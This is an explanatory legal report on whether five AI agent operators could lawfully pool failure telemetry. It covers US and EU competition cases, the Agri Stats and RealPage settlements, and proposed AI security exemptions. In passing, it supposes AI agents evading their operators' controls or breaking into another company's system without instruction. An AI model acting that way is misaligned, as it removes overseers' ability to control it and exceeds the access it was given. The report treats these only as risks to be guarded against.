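Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, without examining their actual effects. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

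The first case on organised information exchange was the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Column & Lumber Company et al. v. United States* (1921). Manufacturers of about a third of the country's hardwood had set up an "Open Competition Plan". Each member sent a central office exact copies of its orders and invoices every day, and reports of its production, stock and prices every month. The office sent back weekly lists of every sale, with the price and the buyer's name. A member that stopped reporting lost access to the reports. Inspectors checked how members graded their timber so that the prices were comparable.

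Members also met 49 times in just over a year and answered questionnaires about how much they planned to produce. The plan's statistician, F. R. Gadd, warned them in a sales report that overproduction would be disastrous. The manufacturers argued that they had never agreed on prices or output. The Court held that their common interest in high prices made up for the lack of a formal agreement, partly because the reports made the discovery of price cuts "inevitable and immediate".

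Four years later, in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court found nothing unlawful in a trade association's exchange of information. The flooring makers collected average costs, freight rates and details of completed sales. Their secretary summarised the figures without showing which member had supplied them, and the association passed the summaries to trade journals and the Department of Commerce. Members discussed the industry's problems at monthly meetings, but not prices. They produced about 70% of the flooring in question, more than twice the hardwood group's market share, so the kind of information and the openness of the exchange mattered more than the size of the group.

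An exchange can be much less organised than either of these and still break the law. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes, with about 90% of shipments in the Southeast, had no reporting system. A firm that wanted to know what a rival had last charged a particular customer asked the rival, and expected to give the same information when asked. The Court considered this enough of an agreement for section 1. It also found that the exchange had kept prices from falling further, even though prices were falling and the number of manufacturers had risen from 30 to 51.

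The Court inferred the harm mainly from the characteristics of the market. A few sellers dominated it, boxes made to the same specifications were interchangeable, and buyers ordered only what they needed at the time. In such a market, a lower price leads only to "a sharing of the existing business at a lower return". This happened to A once its rivals matched its price.

Three justices dissented, including Thurgood Marshall, who thought that new firms could enter the market too easily for the Court to assume harm without proof. Abe Fortas voted with the majority but relied on the evidence, including sharp price cuts at times when some firms had stopped exchanging information. His caution influenced *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), a criminal case about plasterboard makers who checked with one another what they were charging customers. The Court confirmed that such exchanges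 are not illegal per se and can make markets more competitive. It said that the most important factors in judging them are the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and that exchanges of current prices are the most dangerous.

The same reasoning applies to companies as buyers, including as employers. According to Quimbee's *Todd v. Exxon Corporation*, fourteen oil companies with 80% to 90% of the industry shared salary data through a consultant, Towers Perrin. An employee sued, and in 2001 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that she had adequately alleged an unlawful exchange, without deciding whether the companies had broken the law. The court was troubled that the data were current and detailed, that employees couldn't see them, and that the companies met to discuss them.

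The companies defined their jobs differently, which should have made it harder to coordinate pay. According to LexPlug's *Todd v. Exxon Corp*, they overcame this by using jobs at Chevron as benchmarks and applying percentage adjustments to the rest. The hardwood plan's inspectors did similar work. Operators A to E need a common definition of a failed call, which would likewise make it easier for them to compare themselves with one another.

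The table applies the factors from these cases to the five operators.

| Factor | Raises suspicion | Lowers suspicion | Operators A to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market structure | Few firms, similar products, demand that hardly responds to price | Many firms, easy entry, varied products | Five firms, two with 70% of the failures between them |
| Type of data | Prices, costs, output, plans | Facts with little bearing on how firms compete | Failure counts, which may reveal traffic |
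| Age | Current or future | Past, completed transactions | Less than a minute old |
| Aggregation | Figures for named firms or customers | Averages that hide each firm | A total across five unequal firms |
| Who sees the result | Only the rivals | Customers and the public as well | Only the operators, unless they publish it |

Market structure and the age of the data both count against the pool, and it can't change either without defeating its purpose. Its defence therefore depends on the other three factors, above all on publishing information that reveals little about output or price.

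The argument that the pool makes the whole system safer is weaker than it sounds, because courts applying the rule of reason count benefits to competition, not every benefit to society. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the claim that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition. The operators would do better to show that warnings improve what customers buy, for example by reducing the number of failed tasks.

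### When an intermediary becomes the channel

Handing the data to an outside company doesn't remove the risk. In two recent US cases, the outside company was the main defendant.

Agri Stats takes price, output and cost figures directly from meat processors' accounting systems, standardises them and sends detailed reports back to the processors. The US government and six states sued it in 2023. The complaint alleged that Agri Stats collected some of the data as often as weekly, only "loosely anonymized" them, and encouraged processors to raise prices and restrict output. Buyers such as restaurants and grocery shops couldn't get the reports. Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called it "a significant red flag" when companies give their closest competitors information they consider too sensitive for the wider market.

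Agri Stats replied that nobody had shown a market-wide rise in prices or fall in output. The court nevertheless refused to dismiss the case before trial, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). The two sides settled on 7 May 2026, just as the trial was due to start. The proposed terms follow the factors in the older cases closely:

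- Agri Stats must stop selling its reports on non-public sales prices.
- The remaining data must be at least 45 days old on average, and figures that reflect a decision about how much to produce must be at least 90 days old.
- The company may not rank processors or say which ones, or how many, supplied the data. It must report many industry-wide figures no more finely than by quartile, meaning in four groups of equal size. Some reports must cover at least three processors, as Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026) notes.
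- Meat buyers must be able to purchase the reports on similar terms to processors.

When the parties filed the settlement, it still needed approval from a federal court in Minnesota after 60 days of public comment. Private lawsuits continue separately from the government's case. *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* (Martin, 2026) reports that consumers asked for final approval of their own settlement with the company in August, after ten years of litigation.

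RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The software drew on confidential records from competing landlords, including rental applications, new leases and forecasts of how many flats would be occupied. A landlord could benefit from rivals' records without seeing them, because the software used them to calculate the recommended rent. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) also describes built-in rules that tended to push rents up and meetings where landlords discussed their pricing strategies.

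The RealPage settlement sets different rules for training a model and running it. When the software recommends a rent, it may generally use only the landlord's own data and public information. RealPage may use rivals' data to train its models if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from leases still in force. The Justice Department explains that few leases last longer than 12 months and that the right limits depend on the industry. The test is whether the information is still useful for setting prices, so neither this period nor the 45 days in the Agri Stats settlement is a general rule.

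WSOC-TV reports that a judge approved the settlement, although North Carolina's own case against RealPage remained active. MLex reported the approval on 18 May in *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). The same court had approved the government's settlement with the landlord Greystar in March (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026). A final judgment on another landlord, LivCor, came by July (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026).

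The RealPage settlement is awkward for a telemetry pool, which has to use rivals' current data while it is running. The important difference is that RealPage's software set prices, but that difference could disappear unintentionally. If each operator's pricing agent read the pool's feed and raised prices whenever failures increased, all five operators would raise prices at the same time in response to a signal calculated from one another's confidential data. The pool's rules should therefore keep the feed away from any person or program that sets prices.

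### The former safety zone

Until 2023, US companies had a rough numerical guide. In policy statements for the healthcare industry, which firms elsewhere also relied on, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and costs. They would not normally challenge a survey that met three conditions:

- A third party, such as a trade association or a university, managed the survey.
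- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five firms contributed to each published statistic, none accounted for more than 25% of it, and readers couldn't work out any firm's figures.

With an outside body in charge, the five-operator pool meets the condition on management, and it has the minimum number of members. It fails the condition on shares because A contributes 40% of the total and B contributes 30%. New members would have to add 600 failures a minute, raising the total to 1,600, to bring A's share down to 25%. The pool also fails the condition on age, and waiting three months to meet it would make the warnings useless.

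Formally, this matters very little when the data are error counts, because the zone covered prices and costs, and a failure count is neither. An exchange that fell outside the zone was also never illegal for that reason alone. The agencies would examine it under the rule of reason.

But the practical reason for the limit on shares also applies to error counts. B can estimate the count of a contributor as large as A from the total, and then estimate A's traffic from that count. The 40% share is therefore a weakness to the extent that failures indicate output. A simple average of the five operators' failure rates would avoid the problem, because each operator would have a weight of one fifth.

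The age limit matters less for a single minute of data than for a long series, because rivals can learn almost nothing about what to charge from one minute's failures, while a month of totals can show which operators are gaining customers. The pool could therefore send an alarm immediately and hold back the totals for three months or more. Engineers could still use the old totals to improve the alarm, much as RealPage may train its models on old leases.

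The Justice Department withdrew the healthcare statements in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July, as Cadwalader's *In a Once-In-A-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* (2026) recounts. Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the antitrust division, argued that an intermediary can make an exchange more harmful and that modern algorithms can extract a competitor's strategy from old, aggregated data. The criticism is fair, because the limits of three months, five firms and 25% never measured what a reader can infer. The p% rule that statistical offices use comes closer to doing so. But the old limits gave companies a clear standard, and the agencies did not replace it.

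### US guidance since 2024

In December 2024, both agencies also withdrew the broader *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which dated from 2000. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the agencies thought that the guidelines had fallen behind developments such as AI and algorithmic pricing, and that companies might believe the guidelines gave them more protection than the law does. Two FTC commissioners objected to leaving businesses without a replacement. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, now chairs the FTC.

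In February 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines. They asked specifically about information and data sharing and algorithmic pricing, and later extended the comment deadline to 21 May. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November, most of the antitrust experts the Chamber asked about AI safety cooperation opposed a special exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies.

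For now, US operators have to rely on the court cases and what they can infer from the settlements. WilmerHale expects the Agri Stats terms to foreshadow the new guidelines. Even detailed guidelines would still leave operators at legal risk, because they don't bind the courts, and customers who sue under the antitrust laws can claim three times their losses.

### EU law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements, decisions by associations of companies and *concerted practices* that restrict competition. In a concerted practice, companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation without reaching an agreement. If a company receives sensitive information from a rival and stays in the market, EU courts presume that it takes the information into account unless it proves otherwise.

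An exchange restricts competition *by object* if it is so likely to do harm that the authority doesn't have to prove any effect on the market. Otherwise, the authority has to show that the exchange restricts competition *by effect*, meaning that it has actual or likely effects on the market.

The most important recent decision on this distinction is the EU Court of Justice's July 2024 ruling on a group of Portuguese banks, case C-298/22. For more than ten years, the banks had told one another their terms for home loans, consumer credit and business loans, including *spreads*, the margins they added to a reference interest rate. Each month they also exchanged figures for how much each had lent. The Portuguese competition authority treated the exchange itself as the offence and did not accuse the banks of fixing prices.

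The Court held that an information exchange between rival banks can restrict competition by object in a concentrated market that is difficult to enter. It is enough that the information is confidential and strategically important, and that the exchange removes uncertainty about what a rival will do and when. The ruling rests on the exchange of spreads that the banks intended to charge. The Court did not hold that exchanging lending volumes alone would have been enough.

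Exchanging figures on past sales can still restrict competition by effect. In the 1990s, EU courts upheld a decision against tractor manufacturers in the UK that had shared detailed figures on their sales and market shares, but not their prices. Four firms had about 80% of the market. The courts accepted that the exchange was likely to weaken competition, although the European Commission had not shown that it affected prices. This is the most worrying precedent for AI operators, because their traffic figures are equivalent to the manufacturers' sales figures.

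The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines list exchanges of individual companies' current or planned prices, current or future capacity, and commercial strategy among those likely to count as restrictions by object. Aggregated data are less likely to cause problems if they are hard enough to trace back to one company. The guidelines set no minimum number of contributors and no fixed age at which data become harmless.

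The guidelines also describe safeguards for data pools, and these closely match the techniques a telemetry pool would use. Members should see only their own data and the aggregated result, an independent body can run the pool under strict confidentiality, and the pool should collect only what its purpose requires. As in the US, the independent body has to be careful, because it can be fined even if it doesn't compete in the market. In 2015, the Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission could fine AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had organised cartel meetings but didn't trade in the products concerned.

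An exchange that restricts competition can still be lawful under Article 101(3). The companies must prove that it makes production or distribution more efficient or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition remains. Fewer outages could meet the progress and consumer requirements. Indispensability is harder to prove. The operators will struggle to show that they need a published total if an alarm would warn them just as well.

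### Does cryptography remove the problem?

Secure aggregation may not put a pool outside competition law. The argument that it does has several steps, and each needs checking: the operators never see one another's counts, so they learn nothing they could use to soften competition, so they have exchanged nothing, and so no law on exchanges can apply.

Operators never see one another's counts as long as the protocol's assumptions hold and the membership stays fixed. A well-run pool can meet both conditions, so the argument's premise is sound.

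Firms can still learn something useful from a securely aggregated total, as B could when an honestly computed one showed that a rival had taken its customers. Secure aggregation protects the inputs, but competition law is concerned with what the firms can do with the result. RealPage's software could have run in a secure enclave, with every landlord's records encrypted from start to finish, and produced the same rents. The government's complaint about how landlords set their prices would have been just as strong.

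A court would probably reject the claim that the operators have exchanged nothing, because they have signed a contract to supply data in return for a result computed from everyone's data. In *Container*, an unwritten expectation that rivals would return a favour was enough to establish an agreement. A signed contract to run a protocol every minute is much clearer evidence of one, so the dispute would be about the pool's effects, not about whether an agreement existed.

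The argument also doesn't cover what happens outside the protocol. Staff from five rivals would have to meet to define failures, set thresholds and investigate alarms. The hardwood manufacturers' meetings counted against their plan, and discussions between landlords were part of the RealPage complaint. Agreeing on a response to alarms would be riskier. If all five operators promised to cut their agents' activity by a fifth after every alarm, they would have an agreement on output. It is safer for the pool to send a warning and let each operator decide alone how to respond.

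Cryptography still improves the pool's legal position on two of the factors courts consider. It makes aggregation much more reliable than the loose anonymisation alleged against Agri Stats, because no report with individual figures exists. It also limits who sees the data, because the intermediary has nothing to pass on. With an enclave, the operators can prove that the software calculated only the agreed statistic.

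This protection makes supervision harder. Both US settlements provide for a monitor to check that the company complies, but a monitor can't inspect individual counts that nobody kept. The pool should therefore record what it can, including the code it ran, every result it released, who received each one and what its members discussed at meetings.

### Four possible outputs

The pool can lower its legal risk most by choosing carefully what to publish. The ratings below are drawn by analogy from US and EU cases, which concerned timber, boxes, salaries, rents, loans and tractors rather than failed agent calls.

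| Output | What an operator could learn about its rivals | Risk | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm bit, on or off | That failures are unusually high across the pool | Low | No agreed response and no link to pricing |
| A pooled error rate | Whether its own service is more or less reliable than average | Low to moderate | Equal weights, and access for customers |
| Total traffic | Its own market share, and whether customers are moving to its rivals | High if live, moderate if months old | Delay, or publication of deviations only |
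| Capacity or price data | How far its rivals could expand, or what they charge | Very high | Leave it out of the pool |

An alarm bit is the easiest output to defend because it reveals almost nothing about demand or market shares, and it is hard to see how firms could use it to detect a price cut. Publishing it to customers as well would answer the objection the government raised against Agri Stats. Customers could use it, for instance, to postpone a large job until the trouble passes.

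A pooled error rate reveals more, because operators compete on reliability as well as price. If the average is 1% and A's rate is 0.8%, A may decide it is already good enough and spend less on improvements. An operator with a rate of 1.5% would have a reason to spend more, so the overall effect could be to weaken or strengthen competition. *Maple Flooring* is a helpful precedent, since the Court allowed the association to circulate even average costs. But the flooring makers published their figures widely, so a pool that shared the rate only with its members would have a weaker claim to the same treatment.

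Total traffic is more sensitive than total failures because it measures output. Publishing it every minute would expose a rival's price cut more directly than publishing the failure total does. The Agri Stats terms treat information about production decisions as more sensitive than other figures and require it to be twice as old. The more accurately the operators know one another's failure rates, the more the failure total of 1,000 reveals about traffic. The pool can avoid much of the risk by publishing only the sum of the operators' deviations from their own averages.

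Sharing capacity and price data can harm competition even when the data are combined into totals or averages. If the five operators learned that together they had only 3% of their capacity to spare, each would know that its rivals couldn't take many of its customers, so it could raise prices with little risk of losing business. An average of their current prices would show each operator whether it had room to charge more.

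Capacity data is also some of the most useful for predicting failures. The simulated server that got stuck in a retry storm was vulnerable because it was already running at 95% of its capacity. The operators could compute their combined load and capacity in secret and publish only an alarm when the load passed 95%. But all five would also learn from the alarm that capacity was scarce and that it was a good time to raise prices. An alarm based on failures is a much weaker signal of scarcity, so the risk of sharing even a single bit depends on what data the pool calculates it from.

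## Legal exemptions for security information and the dispute over one for AI

Operators that publish only an alarm still take some legal risk. Under the rule of reason, the outcome is uncertain until a court weighs the facts, and customers can sue even if the government sees no problem. In 2015, Congress removed this risk by law for companies that warn one another about cyberattacks. In July 2026, four members of Congress proposed a similar exemption for AI security risks. Two months later, the idea became part of a much bigger argument over whether AI companies may agree to slow down.

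### The exemption for cyberattacks

In the early 2010s, many companies hesitated to tell competitors about attacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The Justice Department and the FTC tried to reassure them in a joint policy statement in April 2014, writing that they did not believe antitrust "is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Warnings about attacks are usually technical and reveal nothing about prices, output or business plans. Schnabel and Crane quote the statement in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security essay in favour of an exemption for AI.

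The statement described how two agencies intended to enforce the law, so it couldn't stop a customer or a state from suing. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which became law in December 2015. Under the Act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange *cyber threat indicators* or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose, or help one another deal with a threat. They have to remove personal information before sharing. The exemption does not cover price-fixing, market division, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition.

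Schnabel and Crane concede that the Act may not have changed much about what was legal. They think its main benefit was certainty, because a company's lawyer could approve an exchange by checking it against a definition instead of analysing a whole market.

That certainty has since weakened. The Act expired after ten years, on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November, let it lapse again for a few days around the start of February 2026, and then extended it to 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). That date still stood on 23 November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

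On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the Act into the annual defence bill. Starks (2026) writes in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that only the House version of the bill contains one. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, will support a long renewal only if Congress also limits how officials may pressure social media companies.

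The lapses are a rough test of how much an exemption matters. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange information about attacks. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says he has not seen "too much change" in sharing, but thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. This is weak evidence, because the lapses were short and companies could expect Congress to renew the Act. But it suggests that an exemption matters more for starting a pool, as operators would have to do for telemetry, than for keeping one going.

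### A cascade without an attacker

Operators A to E could rely on the 2015 Act only if their counts of failed calls fitted its definitions. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may result in an "unauthorized effort to adversely impact" the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system. A retry storm seems to fit the part about availability, since it makes services unavailable. But *effort* suggests that somebody is trying to cause harm, and *unauthorized* suggests that they lack permission. In a retry storm, the requests come from legitimate customers' agents, which are allowed to send them.

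The definition of a cyber threat indicator is broader and includes unusual activity that appears to indicate a security vulnerability, meaning any feature that could help someone defeat a security control. If a faulty tool also let unauthorized users past a login check, the operators could share the failures that pointed to the fault, but a tool that only responds too late has no such vulnerability.

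Some cases are less clear. In its first minutes, a retry storm can look like a deliberate flood of requests, so the operators could argue in good faith that they were investigating an attack. That argument might protect data exchanged during an alarm, but it is unlikely to protect the totals from thousands of normal minutes that the pool needs as a baseline. An AI agent that breaks into another company's system without being told to might also be making an "unauthorized effort", even though no human intended it.

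The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. Daniel thinks the Act's definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but wants Congress to add terms for new problems such as distillation. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, also sees some merit in applying the Act to research that AI companies share, but recommends a clearer exemption. Neither discusses accidental cascades, which the Act does not cover on the most natural reading.

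### The proposed exemption for AI

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105), a U.S. Senate bill, would create an exemption that applies even when no attacker is involved. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and two House members backed the same proposal. It has not become law.

The bill applies to six risks, which it defines as the potential for AI to do any of the following:

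- be stolen, distilled, weaponised or developed by China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or entities they control, in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause a loss of control over it, in a way that is reasonably likely to have a significant impact on security or on national public health or safety;
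- substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for an AI system to monitor it, control it or shut it down;
- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the results above;
- be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The risk to critical infrastructure is the most relevant to a telemetry pool. An accident can qualify, because the test is the effect of a disruption, regardless of who caused it. Suppose electricity companies use agents on all five platforms to balance supply and demand, and a tool that these agents depend on starts to fail. The failures could cut off power to hospitals, so the operators would have a good case for exchanging their counts under the exemption. The exemption probably wouldn't apply if the same number of failures came from agents ordering shoes, even though the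 pooled series would look identical.

Even an enormous commercial cascade might not qualify under S. 5105. The general US definition treats infrastructure as critical if its loss would have a debilitating impact on security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. S. 5105 uses a very similar list for the harm that a disruption must cause, but leaves out economic security. A flash crash that cut share values by $1 trillion without endangering anyone would therefore be hard to bring under the bill, unless a court decided that "security" by itself includes economic security.

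A commercial cascade could also qualify through the risk of losing control of AI. If a retry storm blocked the commands that operators use to stop their agents, the agents would be harder to control, whatever they were buying or selling. The cascade would not qualify on this ground as long as A could still switch its agents off.

Because the bill refers to the *potential* for harm, the operators could collect totals even when there is no emergency, which is difficult to justify under the 2015 Act.

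### An exclusive purpose, and who has to prove it

The operators would have to exchange their data in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill allows an insubstantial part of the activity to serve other purposes, but pooling a total of all failed calls would probably exceed that allowance. Suppose the pool raised 50 alarms in a year, and two concerned power supplies or hospitals. The other 48 would mainly help the operators provide a more reliable service, which is a legitimate aim but not one the bill covers.

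A separate pool for tools that critical infrastructure depends on would come closer to meeting the requirement. It would also contain fewer failures, and perhaps fewer than five operators would have anything to report. The remaining totals would then reveal more about each operator.

The requirement also conflicts with the best defence under ordinary antitrust law, that warnings improve what customers buy. Under S. 5105, if an operator wrote a memo praising the pool for keeping customers happy, the memo would be evidence of a second purpose. The operators' lawyers would have to choose which defence to prepare before anyone wrote the pool's founding documents.

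The exemption is an *affirmative defence*, so a company that is sued must raise it and prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. Customers could still sue, and the operators might have to hand over internal documents and go through much of a trial before they knew whether the exemption protected them. If the defence failed, ordinary law would apply, including triple damages.

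Each operator that receives information would also have to use it for the covered purpose and maintain reasonable internal controls against other uses. If A's pricing agent could read the pool's feed, A might lose its protection. The pool also needs to keep its feed separate from operators' pricing agents under ordinary antitrust law.

The bill does not permit exchanges of price or cost information. That restriction does not cover failure counts, but it also does not cover total traffic or spare capacity, which can be just as sensitive. Nor does the bill exclude customer lists or plans for future competition, as the 2015 Act does. On paper, it would therefore let the operators share more commercially valuable data than the 2015 Act does, provided that they could show an exclusive security purpose.

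### Agreeing on a response

The bill's information-sharing provision would not cover a joint response to alarms, such as a promise to cut agents' activity by a fifth.

A second provision covers agreements to delay or otherwise limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. An agreement to cut the agents' activity would limit the use of AI, so it could qualify if its exclusive purpose was to reduce a covered risk. The operators would first have to send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. There would be no time to do this during a cascade that unfolds in minutes, so they would have to file a standing plan in advance. The bill does not specify whether one notice could cover every later alarm.

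The companies would have to give notice but not wait for permission. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and keeps the notices secret. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop companies that fail to prove an exclusive purpose or whose actions are likely to increase covered risks overall. A joint pause might increase those risks if it let a less careful developer take the lead.

The sponsors' announcement, Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and doesn't mention delays. It quotes a wide range of supporters, including Google, Health-ISAC, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Gail Slater, who led the antitrust division in 2025 and considers the exemption well crafted to minimise the risk to competition.

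The table applies the most natural reading of each law to the five operators.

| Situation | Covered by the 2015 Act? | Covered by S. 5105? |
|---|---|---|
| Operators share details of an attacker who is flooding a tool | Yes | Only if AI creates one of the six risks |
| They share failure counts from an accidental cascade in online shopping | Probably not | Probably not |
| They share failure counts from an accidental cascade that threatens power supplies | Probably not | Probably, if the pool's purpose is narrow enough |
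| They share signs that agents are evading their operators' controls | Arguably, if the agents attack other systems | Probably |
| They share total traffic to follow the market | No | No |
| They agree to cut their agents' activity after an alarm | No | Only to reduce one of the six risks, and after giving notice |

Neither law would affect the position in the EU, so operators with European customers would still have to comply with Article 101.

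### What operators could use today

Without waiting for Congress, the operators could use the Justice Department's business review procedure. Companies describe their plan, and the antitrust division says in a letter whether it currently intends to challenge it. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions.

The division has cleared exchanges of security information in this way before. In 2000, it told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for electricity companies, that it did not intend to challenge a programme for sharing information about threats to their computer systems. In 2014, it gave a similar answer to CyberPoint, which planned a platform where companies could report attacks anonymously.

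Schnabel and Crane object that these procedures often take months, which is too slow if researchers discover a dangerous flaw and need to contact their counterparts at another company. The delay matters less for a telemetry pool, which the operators would spend months designing and might then run for years. A letter's legal limits are more serious. It covers only the plan the companies described, so a new statistic could require a new request. It doesn't bind customers, states or the courts, and the division can change its position.

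The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also limits what customers can claim. Felstead explains that courts judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason and a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages. If a court found that the pool had cost customers $10 million, the operators would owe $10 million instead of $30 million. To get this limit, they must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The government then publishes the members' names and the venture's aims.

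According to Schnabel and Crane, the law seldom helps with AI security because formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving work. Five operators would sign a contract before exchanging their first masks, so this objection hardly applies to them. They would find it hard to show that the pool is research. The law covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so a study of whether pooled failures give early warning should qualify. A permanent alarm service is harder to describe as research, although the law also covers joint production of a service under stricter conditions. The law does not protect agreements that restrict output, or exchanges of cost, sales or price information that the venture doesn't reasonably need.

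The operators could therefore start with a research venture of a year or two, notify the agencies, and request a review letter for a permanent alarm while the study was running. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues similarly in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave companies more room for AI safety work in general than the debate suggests.

### The argument over slowing down

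Most of the public dispute since September 2026 has been about agreements to slow AI development, not shared statistics. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down so that safety measures could improve. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work.

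Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less, and they seek triple damages and a court order on behalf of subscribers nationwide.

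The plaintiffs accept that any company may decide on its own to slow down, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. That argument seems weak, because a company can ask whether a plan would be legal without having agreed to carry it out. The plaintiffs may get more help from OpenAI's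 policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The case is at an early stage. A win for the plaintiffs would not make pooling failure counts illegal, because they are challenging a limit on the products that companies offer. But the case shows how quickly customers can sue over cooperation that companies describe as a safety measure.

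AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is anything that protects an established company from competitors.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In August, he had cited almost weekly model releases as evidence of healthy competition (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). Anyone who measures competition that way is likely to see a joint slowdown as harmful. A pool that only publishes warnings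 is less concerning because it doesn't delay releases.

### Exemption, guidance or ordinary law

Schnabel and Crane want a statute because guidance from federal agencies can't protect companies from private lawsuits or claims under state law. They argue that uncertainty alone prevents useful cooperation, because company lawyers have to analyse each case in detail and busy researchers give up before they get an answer. Small developers also have less money for legal advice.

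Their main example is distillation. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had to be cautious about antitrust law even when discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Meserole also said that US models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from 12 to 18 months to 4 to 6 months, partly because of distillation.

However, much of the evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation comes from AI companies and their representatives, who would benefit from a statutory exemption. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information, and Schnabel and Crane acknowledge that rivalry may play a part. Schnabel and Crane are not neutral about the bill either, because they developed their own proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors.

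Supporters of guidance think agencies can adapt to new technology more easily than Congress can. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey warned that a statute could lock in rules that soon become obsolete. The 2015 Act supports this view, because its definitions don't mention AI and Congress has been unable to agree on a long renewal, let alone an update. Another expert said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and feared that an exemption would make this easier.

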